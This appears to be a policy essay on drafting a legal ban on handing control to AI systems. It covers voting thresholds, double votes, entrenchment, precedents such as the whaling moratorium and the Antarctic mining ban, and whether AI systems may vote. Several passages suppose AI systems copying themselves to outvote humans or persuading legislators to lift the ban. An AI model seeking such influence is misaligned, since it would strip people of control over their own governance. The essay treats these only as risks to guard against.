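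Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, found that a threshold of 64 per cent, just above 1 − 1/*e* (63.2 per cent), rules out such circles if voters' attitudes are similar enough. Roughly, this means that opinion gathers around a centre instead of splitting into separate camps. Under their conditions, there is always some proposal that no rival can beat with 64 per cent of the vote. The three groups above fail this condition, which is why a 64 per cent threshold doesn't prevent a circle among them. Opinion on succession may fail it too, since the people who told Bryson Gillette Insights that they would never allow superhuman AI look like a separate camp. The result therefore doesn't show that 64 per cent is a safe threshold for lifting the ban.

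### Protection or privilege

In *Counting the Many*, the book Vermeule was reviewing, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg lists the usual defences of supermajority rules: they keep institutions stable, encourage consensus and protect vulnerable minorities. She thinks the rules do these things badly. They began as a remedy for unanimity, as in medieval papal elections, where waiting for every cardinal to agree could go on indefinitely. Constitution writers only later used them to restrain majorities.

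Her examples include cases in which large majorities lost. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality between the sexes into the US Constitution, failed in 1982, three states short, and she calculates that seven votes in three state senates made the difference. In 2005, 57.7 per cent of voters in British Columbia supported a new electoral system, but the government had required 60 per cent. She also discusses California's 2008 vote to take away same-sex couples' right to marry, which passed with 52.3 per cent. A higher threshold would have protected those couples, but similar rules have also protected people who were oppressing a minority. In the US Senate, opponents of civil rights laws used the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators prevent a vote. *When Should the Majority Rule?* lists slaveholders and, later, defenders of segregation among those who benefited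 from restraints on majorities.

Schwartzberg also objects on principle. If citizens' judgements deserve equal respect, a rule that lets 40 people overrule 60 needs a justification for giving the 40 more weight. She allows exceptions where there is good reason to favour one outcome, as with juries and a narrow set of civil and political rights.

A succession ban resembles the jury case. Courts require more than a bare majority to convict because punishing an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one, so *L* is larger than *G*. But a permanent ban on a good succession affects the whole future, while a wrongful acquittal affects one trial.

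There is also a democratic argument for a higher threshold that doesn't depend on *L* and *G*. Majority rule is easier for the losers to accept because they may win next time. If 51 per cent vote for succession, there may be no next vote, and one year's majority will have overruled all later ones. Keeping the ban leaves later majorities free to lift it, at least on paper. A drafter who respects majorities should therefore want evidence that support for succession lasts, and meeting a high threshold on a single day is only indirect evidence of that.

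Her warning about powerful minorities still applies. Under a two-thirds rule, nobody could tell from the vote count whether the blocking third consisted of people afraid for their children or of inspectors and professionals whose jobs depend on the ban.

### Whether written thresholds predict change

This assumes that written thresholds affect how often rules change, and political scientists disagree about that. In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, Lutz complained that his colleagues had done little to test whether constitutional designs have their intended effects. He examined every amendment to the constitutions of the fifty American states since 1776 and compared the patterns with those in 32 national constitutions. He found that an equation with two variables, the length of the constitution and the difficulty of amending it, closely matched actual amendment rates. Longer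 constitutions change more often because they contain more details that go out of date, and harder procedures make changes less frequent.

Twenty years later, *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) reached a nearly opposite conclusion. In data on 790 past and present constitutions, features of the formal amendment rule had no statistically significant effect, and some of the estimated effects ran in the opposite direction from the one expected. A country's "amendment culture", meaning its shared attitudes to changing the constitution, predicted amendments better.

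They measured this culture by how often a country had amended its previous constitution, which doesn't measure attitudes. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that this oddly makes United States culture count as frozen, because nobody amended the Articles of Confederation, which were in force for less than a decade. Countries also often carry their amendment rule over into a new constitution, so the old amendment rate may partly reflect the old rule.

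Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, attributes the finding to poorly chosen variables and methods. He offers a new index for 94 democracies, based on how many separate actors must agree to an amendment and how far apart their positions are. An easy procedure may go unused because people are happy with what they have, but a hard one can stop change that most people want. An average over many countries can hide this.

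For a moratorium, Tsebelis's account seems more useful, because a high threshold could stop legislators from lifting the ban, while a low one would only allow them to. Attitudes would matter too. If legislators had never amended the ban in fifty years, even to correct a definition, proposing to lift it might seem improper whatever the threshold. None of these studies closely matches this case, though, because they count how often people amend constitutions, and people can lift a succession ban and act on it only once.

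### The whaling moratorium

The whaling moratorium stayed in force past its written deadline for review, largely because of a voting threshold. In 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission set the catch limit for commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. They voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, according to Caron's *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission* (1995). The measure needed 75 per cent of the votes cast and received 78. The clause that set the limit also required members to assess its effects by 1990 at the latest and to "consider modification".

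Supporters of the ban had described it as temporary. Morishita (2013), in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, quotes British delegates saying in 1981 that they wanted "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". In 1982 Spain's delegate called it a temporary interruption. Morishita defends whaling and chooses quotations that suit him, but the text of the clause supports him here. NOAA Fisheries, a US government agency, still calls the measure "a temporary ban" in *International Whaling Commission*.

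Caron explains in a footnote why the whaling moratorium lasted. Changing a catch limit takes a three-quarters vote, whether the change imposes the limit or removes it. The members had promised to reassess the moratorium, but it didn't need their reapproval to continue, so from the day they adopted it, just over a quarter of them could keep it in force.

By 1992 the commission's Scientific Committee had done the work that the clause called for and had a method for calculating catches that would not endanger whale populations. When the commission failed to adopt the method in 1993, the committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned, asking what the point was of having a scientific committee. The commission adopted the method in 1994, but wanted a monitoring and enforcement system in place before anyone used the method. Delegates met more than forty times over more than ten years and never agreed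 on a system. Morishita says that opponents of whaling added a new condition whenever the other side accepted the last. The opponents said that whaling countries had refused international observers on their ships and wouldn't pay for enforcement.

In 2006 supporters of whaling passed, by one vote, a resolution declaring the whaling moratorium "no longer necessary". The moratorium stayed in force because resolutions need only a simple majority, while binding changes to catch limits need three-quarters, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) explains. In 2018 Japan proposed allowing a simple majority to set quotas, according to a campaign group, the Animal Welfare Institute (2018). The International Whaling Commission rejected Japan's package and affirmed the moratorium, as IISD (2018) reported, and Japan left the commission the following year.

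At the International Whaling Commission's 2024 meeting, members backed the moratorium on commercial whaling by 37 votes to 12, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. The latest attempt to reopen the question, a resolution proposing a route back to commercial whaling, was withdrawn on the last day of the October 2026 meeting in Hobart, Tasmania, as Alberts reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026).

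The threshold also makes it harder to increase protection for whales. In 2024 a proposed South Atlantic sanctuary received 40 votes to 14, one vote short of three-quarters by Earth Negotiations Bulletin's count. In 2026 it fell four votes short. Greenpeace pointed out that two supporters, Finland and Luxembourg, were absent, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*.

These votes give a rough idea of what other rules might have done. If a simple majority could have lifted the moratorium, it might have ended in 2006. If renewal had required a three-quarters majority, the moratorium would probably have ended that year too. The 2024 vote, at 75.5 per cent, would have met that threshold, but one country changing sides would have reversed the result. These are only illustrations, since governments would have campaigned harder and recruited more allies if the votes had counted for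 more.

Governments that voted in 1982 for a pause in whaling and a review got a ban that a minority could keep indefinitely. That may be a good result, as people who think it is wrong to kill whales believe, but it isn't what those governments voted for. The drafters of a succession ban could avoid this by stating, in the clause that promises a review, what share of votes could change the ban afterwards. If that share is three-quarters, they shouldn't call the ban temporary without saying so.

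### Waiting periods and double votes

Another approach would be to require two majorities several years apart. Supporters of whaling had a majority of one in the 2006 vote, but by 2018 the commission was affirming the moratorium again. This rule would have stopped the brief majority from ending the ban, without giving a quarter of the members a permanent veto.

Several countries require parliament to approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. Sweden has long had this rule, and both votes must be on the same text. In Finland, the first vote needs a simple majority and the second needs two-thirds. The election gives voters a chance to replace the people who proposed the change, and it prevents a government that expects to lose power from rushing the change through alone.

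Two votes can also be more accurate than one. Suppose the council of nine must approve lifting the moratorium by five votes, and after an election nine new members with fresh evidence must do so again. If succession would be bad, the moratorium is wrongly lifted only if both councils make the mistake, which happens about 1.0 per cent of the time. If succession would be good, at least one council wrongly blocks it 18.8 per cent of the time. A single vote requiring six of nine does worse, wrongly lifting the moratorium 2.5 per cent of the time and wrongly keeping it 27.0 per cent of the time. Two votes do better because eighteen people judge the question instead of nine, so the improvement disappears if the later council just repeats the earlier one's view. Each error then happens 9.9 per cent of the time, the same as with a single five-vote majority. A drafter could get some of the benefit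 by requiring a new investigation between the votes, by people who had no part in the old one.

Schwartzberg favours this kind of arrangement, with majority votes separated in time and then ratification. In *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, the law professor Eric Posner finds this inconsistent, because she objects to supermajorities for favouring the status quo and then arranges majority votes so that they favour it as well. Both rules do make change harder, but a supermajority tests how widely people agree on one day, while a double vote tests whether agreement lasts. For a decision that nobody can reverse, lasting agreement seems at least as important. A double vote also leaves less power with a determined minority than a supermajority rule does. Kwiek (2012), in *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, finds that when a committee must keep voting until one option reaches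 a supermajority, power moves from the median voter towards more extreme ones.

A waiting period is simpler than a compulsory second vote. Legislators vote to lift the ban, and the decision takes effect two years later unless they cancel it. This gives whistleblowers and independent researchers time to come forward. But after the vote to lift, succession becomes the default, so if one chamber wants to cancel and the other doesn't, the transfer goes ahead. With a compulsory second vote, a deadlock leaves the ban in force. The ban also has to remain fully in force between the votes, or developers will treat the first vote as permission and take steps that legislators can't undo at the second.

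Elections are a crude check, because people vote on taxes, hospitals and candidates all at once. A party could win on the economy and claim a mandate to end human control. A separate referendum would help, though it would also raise the question of who may vote. The law should also set a minimum gap of several years between the legislature's two votes. Otherwise, legislators could vote a week before an election and again a week after it, and no one would have time to learn anything in between.

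Finland also has a fast route. If five-sixths of the votes cast favour treating an amendment as urgent, parliament can skip the election and pass it at once by a two-thirds majority. Supporters of a quick succession would claim urgency, perhaps by arguing that a rival country was about to hand control to AI first. A succession ban could include a fast route for tightening the ban or restoring it after a lapse, since legislators could reverse either step later, but it shouldn't include one for lifting it.

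## Entrenchment clauses and rules for changing the rules

A rule requiring two votes to lift the ban, with an election between them, is useless if legislators can repeal the rule by an ordinary vote and lift the ban the same day. Drafters can prevent this by entrenching the rule, which means making it harder to change than ordinary law. They have to decide how firmly to entrench the ban and how firmly to entrench the clause on changing it.

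### From ordinary law to eternity clauses

A moratorium with no entrenchment is an ordinary statute, which any later majority can repeal. Constitutions usually offer more protection by requiring a supermajority, a second vote or a referendum to amend them. They can also protect some clauses more than others. Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* describes New Mexico's constitution of 1911, which let a simple majority of voters approve most amendments but required three-quarters of the voters statewide and two-thirds in every county to change four sections on voting and education. In 1968, after eleven failed attempts to amend one of these sections, the state's supreme court struck down the county requirement because it violated the principle of one person, one vote.

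Separate amendment tiers would suit a moratorium. Legislators should be able to correct a bad definition or give inspectors new powers by an ordinary vote, even if a transfer of control is much harder to approve.

Some constitutions forbid certain changes altogether. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law prohibits any amendment that affects the federal system or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule that all state authority comes from the people. This prohibition arguably already stops German legislators from amending the constitution to hand state authority permanently to AI systems, though that reading is untested. Under Article 146, however, the Basic Law lapses if the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

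Suber calls entrenchment complete if it forbids a change outright, and incomplete if it only makes the change harder. Completely entrenching a ban on succession would mean adopting the permanent human-favouring default on the first day, so the ban would not be a moratorium.

### Repealing the ban in two steps

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, use a law that bans bicycles from a park to illustrate the main drafting problem. The law also says that repealing the ban takes a two-thirds majority, but a simple majority can first repeal that requirement and then the ban. Adding another clause to protect the requirement doesn't help, because a simple majority can start by repealing the new clause. The solution is a clause that also covers itself, so that repealing either the ban or the clause takes a two-thirds majority.

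Californians used the two-step route in 2000. Local school bonds needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement through a statewide ballot measure. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, report that a measure lowering it to 55 per cent passed with 53.4 per cent, less than either the old requirement or the new one.

New Mexico's constitution had a similar gap. One clause allowed changes to the main amendment procedure only through a convention, but nothing protected that clause. In 1970 the state's attorney general advised that voters could repeal it by ordinary amendment. Article 79(3) doesn't list itself among the provisions it protects either, although most German constitutional lawyers read it as self-protecting. The drafters of a moratorium shouldn't rely on such a reading, since one more phrase would make the protection explicit.

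Legislators can also get around an entrenched law without repealing it. In Posner and Vermeule's examples, legislators facing an entrenched ban on bicycles in a park could define a bicycle as a two-wheeler made before 1900, fine any police officer who tickets a cyclist, or reopen the park as a "recreational area". Under a succession ban, they might call a governing AI system an adviser or stop paying the inspectors. Posner and Vermeule aren't very worried, because courts deal with disguised conflicts between laws all the time. But while a court can order bicycles out of a park after the fact, a ruling on succession has to come before the transfer, so the ban should suspend any disputed transfer of control until a court has decided.

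Whether an amendment rule can lawfully change itself is an old puzzle. The legal philosopher Alf Ross thought this was contradictory, because the new rule would owe its validity to the old rule that it contradicts. Suber answers that 47 American states have amended their amendment clauses without anyone challenging the change on that ground. He argues that if law worked by strict logic, a clause that forbade its own repeal could never be repealed. In practice, he thinks a change becomes valid if citizens and officials accept it.

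If Suber is right, no wording can make a ban unbreakable. A later generation convinced that succession would be good could lift even a "permanent" ban. An impatient government could also ignore the amendment procedure and hope people accept the result, and after a succession people might have no power to reject it.

### Voting rules that survive a vote on themselves

Barbera and Jackson ask which voting rules would last if people used each rule to decide whether to keep it. They call a rule self-stable if no rival rule could attract enough votes to replace it.

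Suppose a council of ten will vote on lifting the ban, and its members don't yet know how they will vote. Six are eager, each with a 99 per cent chance of ending up in favour, and four are cautious, each with a 1 per cent chance. Each member wants the voting rule most likely to produce the outcome they end up favouring. The eager members do best if lifting the ban takes four votes. If exactly four people favour lifting it, any given eager member has about a two in three chance of being among them, but if exactly three do, the chance is just under half. By the same reasoning, the cautious members do best if lifting the ban takes eight votes.

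If the council starts with a simple majority rule, the six eager members can lower the requirement from six votes to four. Four votes can then change the rule again, so the four cautious members can raise the requirement to eight. It stays there because the six eager members don't have enough votes to lower it. These changes might not matter much for ordinary laws, but while the requirement is four votes, a minority of the council could lift a succession ban.

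In another example with five voters, no voting rule is stable. When the rule requires three votes, three of the voters can lower the requirement, and when it requires two, the other two can raise it. Barbera and Jackson address this with a separate rule for changing the voting rule. If ordinary decisions take a simple majority and changing that rule takes unanimity, the arrangement is always stable. Requiring two-thirds to change the rule often works too, but it fails if two-thirds of the voters prefer some other rule.

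Their model assumes that losing voters are equally disappointed whichever way the vote went. Anyone who thinks a bad succession would be far worse than a needless delay would want a higher requirement than the model predicts. The result still gives the drafter a reason to make the voting rule at least as hard to change as the ban.

### Whether one legislature may bind the next

British and American lawyers have traditionally held that a legislature can't bind its successors. Posner and Vermeule want to abandon this principle. They argue that entrenchment lets a government make promises people can rely on and keeps disputes from reopening every year. An entrenched ban on AI judges, for instance, would give people more reason to train as judges.

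Posner and Vermeule also call sunset clauses the "mirror image" of entrenching clauses. A sunset clause prevents later legislators from keeping a law by doing nothing, while an entrenching clause prevents them from ending it by ordinary repeal. Almost everyone accepts sunsets, so Posner and Vermeule see no principled reason to reject entrenchment.

The comparison has a weakness, because a simple majority can pass an expired law again but cannot repeal an entrenched one. Posner and Vermeule reply that this objection assumes what it is meant to prove, namely that later legislators are entitled to get their way by passing a law. Either way, in the case of AI succession, a sunset clause could bind the people of 2100 more tightly than an entrenching clause would. If the ban expires and AI systems take permanent control, no later majority can bring it back, whereas later generations could still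 try to assemble the two-thirds needed to repeal an entrenched ban.

Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, defend the traditional principle, arguing that the US Constitution prohibits legislative entrenchment, which would in effect let Congress pass constitutional amendments by majority vote. They rely on early comments by Madison, while Posner and Vermeule point out that his 1790 letter to Jefferson treats laws that legislators can't revoke at will as a separate category.

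Rappaport and McGinnis accept some entrenchment as desirable policy. They presume that it should be symmetric, so a law that takes a two-thirds vote to repeal should also have needed two-thirds to pass. They expect laws with such broad support to be better, which makes up for the danger of making them hard to repeal. Without symmetry, a temporary majority could entrench its own preferences.

This is a sensible minimum, but it may not prevent confusion about how long a ban is meant to last. The whaling moratorium met it, since adopting and lifting that ban took the same majority, and its supporters still disagreed about how long it should last. The drafters of a succession ban should therefore hold a separate vote on the entrenching clause, so that nobody who votes for a pause entrenches it unknowingly. They could also pass the ban as ordinary law and entrench it after the next election, if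 enough legislators still wanted to. That would guard against entrenching a ban passed in a panic, though the ban would be easy to repeal in the meantime.

Later generations would still be constrained in some ways if the ban weren't entrenched. Levinson and Sachs (2015) compare formal entrenchment, which the law condemns, with tolerated methods that have similar effects, such as changing who can vote or moving decisions to courts and agencies. If a company made its AI systems indispensable to hospitals and power grids, later legislators might find it very hard to remove them, whatever the statute allowed.

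### Whether rigid constitutions last longer

People can also get rid of a rigid rule by replacing the whole constitution. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated that half of national constitutions written since 1789 lasted less than about nineteen years, the same as Jefferson's figure. Constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer, perhaps because people could repair them instead of replacing them.

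This is a correlation across very different countries, and it is in some tension with Ginsburg and Melton's later finding that formal amendment rules have little effect on how often countries amend. If that finding is right, constitutions may last because countries are in the habit of amending them, not because of how the procedure is worded. Either way, the evidence doesn't support the common assumption that making a text harder to change makes it last.

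*Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* offers a theory of why rigid rules fail. When voters' preferences keep moving in one direction, entrenched law eventually becomes as unstable as ordinary law, but less popular. Suppose there are nine legislators. The first wants AI systems to run one ministry, the second wants two, and so on up to nine, and each wants one more every year. They vote on one ministry at a time. Under majority rule, the number follows the middle legislator from five to six to seven. If each change needs seven votes, it goes from three to four to five. The law changes every year under both rules, but the seven-vote rule always keeps the number two below what the middle legislator wants.

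Full succession doesn't come in such small steps. If opinion moved steadily towards succession, a heavily entrenched ban might hold for decades while resentment grew, until people replaced the constitution that contained it. They would then decide about succession without any careful procedure. Versteeg and Zackin use data from national and American state constitutions to dispute the idea that constitutions exist mainly to entrench broad principles, so a drafter need not assume that a constitutional ban must be nearly unamendable.

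### Protection that weakens with time

The US Constitution entrenched a clause for a fixed period. Article I barred Congress from prohibiting the import of enslaved people before 1808, and Article V barred any amendment affecting that clause before then. Delegates from the Deep South wanted the trade protected, and the compromise protected it for twenty years. After that, an ordinary majority in Congress could end it.

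The expiry of the protection allowed Congress to end the trade but didn't require it to. In March 1807 Congress passed a ban that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution permitted. Slaveholders had also prepared for the date. South Carolina reopened its ports to the trade in 1803, and traders brought in roughly 40,000 enslaved Africans before the ban took effect. If a succession ban became easier to lift on a set date, the law would have to stop developers from installing irreversible systems in the years before that date.

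The environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty is a closer model, because it entrenches a prohibition and changes the rules after a long period. Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1991) prohibits "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". The protocol replaced an agreement that would have permitted regulated mining. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*, governments had finalised that agreement in 1988, but Australia and France refused to bring it into force.

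The Madrid Protocol, which protects the Antarctic environment, entered into force in 1998. Until 2048, changing it requires the unanimous agreement of the consultative parties, the states with a vote in Antarctic decisions. After that, any consultative party may call a review conference. Under Article 25, the conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of all parties, if that majority includes three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991.

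The requirement falls by less than it seems to, because the amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the current consultative parties ratify it, including all 26 of the 1991 group. Any one of those 26 states can therefore still block it. But if an amendment hasn't taken effect within three years of its adoption, any party may give notice and leave the protocol two years later. This walk-out provision makes a veto risky, because states that want to mine could leave by about 2053.

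The negotiators also ruled out deleting the ban without replacing it. The explanatory notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013* state that the prohibition can't be removed unless a binding legal regime on mining is in force. Under Article 25, that regime must include an agreed way to decide whether mining is acceptable and, if so, on what conditions. If the states can't agree on a regime, the ban continues.

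According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, the mining ban does not expire in 2048 and no review will take place automatically, though some people believe otherwise. The same source says that the ban stays in force indefinitely unless it is amended, and that the parties declared a "strong and unequivocal commitment" to it in 2016. They have given up little by keeping the ban so far, since mining under Antarctic ice would be extremely expensive. The weaker protection won't apply until 2048, so nobody knows how well it will work.

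The Antarctic protocol's requirement for a replacement regime is the best provision to borrow for a succession ban. Legislators could not lift the ban until binding rules set out which transfers to allow, to which systems and on what terms, so a single successful safety test could not lift it for every AI system. The protocol's walk-out provision would be much more dangerous in a succession treaty, because a state that left might decide the question of succession for everyone rather than damage part of one continent.

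Lowering the threshold over time also assumes that people will judge better later. With a seven-vote rule, the earlier council of nine wrongly lifted the ban 0.4 per cent of the time and wrongly kept it 53.7 per cent of the time. If research raises each member's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, a six-vote rule lowers both figures, to 0.3 and 8.6 per cent. But if persuasive AI systems reduce each member's accuracy to 60 per cent, a six-vote rule wrongly lifts the ban 9.9 per cent of the time. The drafter can't know in advance which will happen, so the law should make a lower threshold depend on a review finding that people have become better at judging AI systems, rather than on a set date alone. The AI systems in question should have no part in that finding.

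### A promise its author can rewrite

A company's own policy may have no outside protection. In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original statement that the safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training. On 24 February 2026 the company issued a new version without the commitment to pause.

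Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It also made some commitments that depend on what competitors do.

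This argument may be right, but the company also acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before the promise had required it to pause on those grounds. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers regard this as a broken commitment, and that some now think such promises from AI companies are worthless. In the company's defence, it had called the policy voluntary and says it always intended a "living document". Anthropic's web page lists three further versions by the end of May 2026.

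No outsider had to agree to the change. A parliament that bans AI succession by ordinary statute has much the same freedom to lift the ban, and could just as easily decide that a rival's behaviour had made the ban unwise. The parliament might be right, but a compulsory second vote would at least let other people test its argument before the ban ended.

### Entrenching the duty to reconsider

A drafter could also reverse the usual arrangement by entrenching the duty to reconsider the ban and leaving the ban itself open to amendment. The main argument for doing so is that a mistake would do less harm. A pointless duty would waste the money spent on a commission and some legislative time each generation, while people could lose most of the value of the future if an entrenched ban turned out to be wrong.

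If nearly every legislator thought human control was sacred by 2070, under this design they could keep the ban at every review, but they couldn't abolish the reviews or make the ban permanent, as the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did when they extended their treaty indefinitely in 1995. Advocates of succession would still get a hearing even with almost no political support.

The design does much worse if a narrow majority wants succession immediately. If an ordinary vote can amend the ban, that majority can lift it before the next review, leaving the constitutional duty to reconsider with no ban to apply to. So the drafter also has to entrench the procedure for lifting the ban, including the two votes, the years between them and the replacement regime. The ban would then be easier to change than the duty to reconsider it, but harder to change than an ordinary law.

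Repealing the duty can require a very high threshold, perhaps three-quarters in two separate votes, because keeping it by mistake does so little harm. The same threshold should apply to changing the clause that sets it, or a later majority could lower the threshold first and then repeal the duty. Lifting the ban could require a simple majority in each of the two votes, because wrongly lifting it and wrongly keeping it would both be harmful.

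Legislators might ignore a duty to review the moratorium. Oklahoma's constitution requires a vote at least every twenty years on whether to call a constitutional convention, but the last such vote was in 1970. A moratorium should therefore let someone else, such as a court or a fixed number of citizens by petition, start a review that legislators have neglected.

The drafter also has to entrench the definition of who may vote. Otherwise an ordinary majority could give the vote to millions of AI systems, which could then help meet whatever threshold the law set for lifting the ban.

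## Who is entitled to vote on the ban

In February 1959 Swiss men voted on whether women should be able to vote in national elections, and about two-thirds of them voted no. Amending the constitution took only a majority of voters and of cantons, but the women who wanted this amendment couldn't vote for it. They had to wait until 1971, when men approved it by about two to one.

A ban on AI succession could become permanent in the same way, even if it were easy to amend. If a bare majority in a referendum could lift it but only humans could vote, humans would keep control of the future for as long as the ban lasted, while the beings who might gain most from lifting it would have no vote or not exist yet. The 1971 result shows that a privileged electorate can change its mind. But Swiss women had spent decades trying to persuade their husbands, brothers and sons, and AI successors can't try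 to persuade voters before they are built.

### Who counts as affected

One popular answer, which political theorists call the all-affected principle, is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017) writes in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, "I should want to have a say in decisions that significantly affect my life."

Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argues that the principle of giving a vote to everyone a decision actually affects is circular, because who is affected depends on the result, and the result depends on who votes. He thinks the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything.

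A vote on succession is an extreme case because its outcome determines whether the successors ever exist. Lifting the ban would affect them more than anyone, but if voters keep it, there are no successors to be affected. Goodin's broader reading would include possible successors either way, but there are too many possible minds to consult, and for every design that would enjoy running a galaxy, an engineer could describe another that would hate it.

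Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* that we can't affect people who live several generations from now, so the all affected principle doesn't require us to include them. The usual reason is Shiller's point that our choices determine who will exist. The same reasoning would exclude possible AI successors and the humans of 2300, so only those who exist at the time of the vote would have a claim to take part.

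This rule is at least workable, but it determines only who votes. A voter could still agree with Shiller that a future full of better lives is worth bringing about, and vote to lift the ban for that reason.

Those who already exist may have very different amounts at stake. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss weighting each person's vote in proportion to how much a decision affects them. They also discuss a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions. Proportional weights would require measuring the stakes, and a conscious AI system that might live for a million years could claim more weight than a whole town. Under the equal-total system, advocates of succession could use all their voting power to lift the ban, since human votes would hardly matter after succession. Opponents would want to save some of theirs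 because they would expect to keep voting on other issues, such as taxes and hospitals.

In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin adds that even if everyone in the world had a vote, there should be some limits on what they could decide. A vote to end human self-government forever might well fall outside those limits. But a drafter who applied the limits strictly would make the ban permanent.

### Governments, citizens, experts and assemblies

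Under a treaty, governments would normally cast the votes. A majority of United Nations members can represent less than a tenth of the world's population, and the draft superintelligence treaty would concentrate power further, in a council of two states. Governments also bargain across issues, so a small country might trade its vote on succession for a loan or a fishing agreement.

A referendum would put the question to the people who stand to lose control. But in an electorate of 40 million, a single vote almost never changes the result, so each voter has little reason to spend weeks studying machine consciousness. Children, who would live longest with the decision, would have no vote.

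A body of experts would understand the evidence better, though members who trained in the same few laboratories might all make the same mistake. Expertise also doesn't give anyone the authority to accept a risk for everyone else. A neuroscientist may know more than a bus driver about whether a machine can feel pain, but has no better claim to decide whether humans should give up control.

A citizens' assembly is meant to produce informed votes from ordinary people. Organisers choose members by lot, and the members hear evidence over several months before they vote. In 2016 and 2017, an assembly of 99 members considered Ireland's constitutional ban on abortion, which voters had adopted in 1983. Of the members who voted, 64 per cent recommended making abortion lawful without restriction as to reason. In a referendum in May 2018, 66 per cent of voters chose to repeal the ban.

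Irish opinion had been moving that way for years, so the assembly may not have changed the result. But it got politicians to face an entrenched moral question that many had avoided. An assembly on succession could do the same, although whoever chose its witnesses would have a lot of influence. A hundred people also can't consent for eight billion, so the assembly would be more useful for preparing a referendum than for replacing one.

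### Trustees for possible successors

People already speak for others who can't speak for themselves. Guardians represent young children in court. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, and two guardians represent it, one nominated by the government and one by the Māori groups with interests in the river. Under a moratorium, appointed trustees could speak for the AI systems that might succeed humanity.

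A river's guardians can see when somebody pollutes it, but trustees for AIs that don't exist yet would have no comparable harm to observe, because their clients' interests would depend on designs that nobody had chosen. The trustees couldn't assume that their clients would want to exist, since a being that is never created can't miss anything. A conscientious trustee might spend more time opposing designs for AIs that would be likely to suffer than arguing for succession.

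If the trustees had votes, the people who appointed them could decide the outcome. Ten trustees on a council of a hundred would give the appointing minister a bloc of ten votes. It would be safer to let trustees question witnesses and require written answers, but not vote. They could do this at the ten-yearly commission, where the team arguing for succession might otherwise focus on how clever the successors would be and say little about how their lives would go.

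### AI systems as voters

Some AI systems already exist, so their claim to a vote doesn't depend on how the vote turns out. If any of them have interests, the all-affected principle supports giving them a say.

The biggest practical problem is copying. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. Suppose 70 per cent of a country's 40 million voters want to keep the ban. They outnumber the other voters by 16 million. If one AI system copied itself every day and each copy did the same, there would be more than 16 million of them after 24 days, provided there were enough computers to run them.

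Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. One modification would give AI systems a fixed share of the total vote, however many of them there were. If that share were 10 per cent and all AI systems voted to lift the ban, a majority for lifting it would require just over 44 per cent of human voters. With a 25 per cent share, it would require just over a third. Nobody could then outvote humans by making more copies, but whoever made the most copies would still control the AI share.

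The law could also give less weight to voters who closely resemble each other. A designer could get around this by varying traits that have nothing to do with politics, such as each copy's favourite colour. Giving one vote to each developer's family of systems would keep copies from adding votes, but it would in effect give the vote to the developer.

A rule that only humans may vote would still have to deal with people who become software. Bostrom and Shulman think that an accurate enough computer emulation of someone's brain would be conscious and could count as that person's survival. A citizen who survived this way would have a strong claim to keep her vote, but not to gain another vote for each copy of herself.

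They also propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. On that principle, a conscious AI system's interests shouldn't be ignored just because it is software. But equal moral status doesn't require equal treatment in every respect. One of their examples is a limit on the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. Similarly, children have full moral status but can't vote. A drafter could therefore accept that some AI systems matter as much as people do and still deny them a vote on succession.

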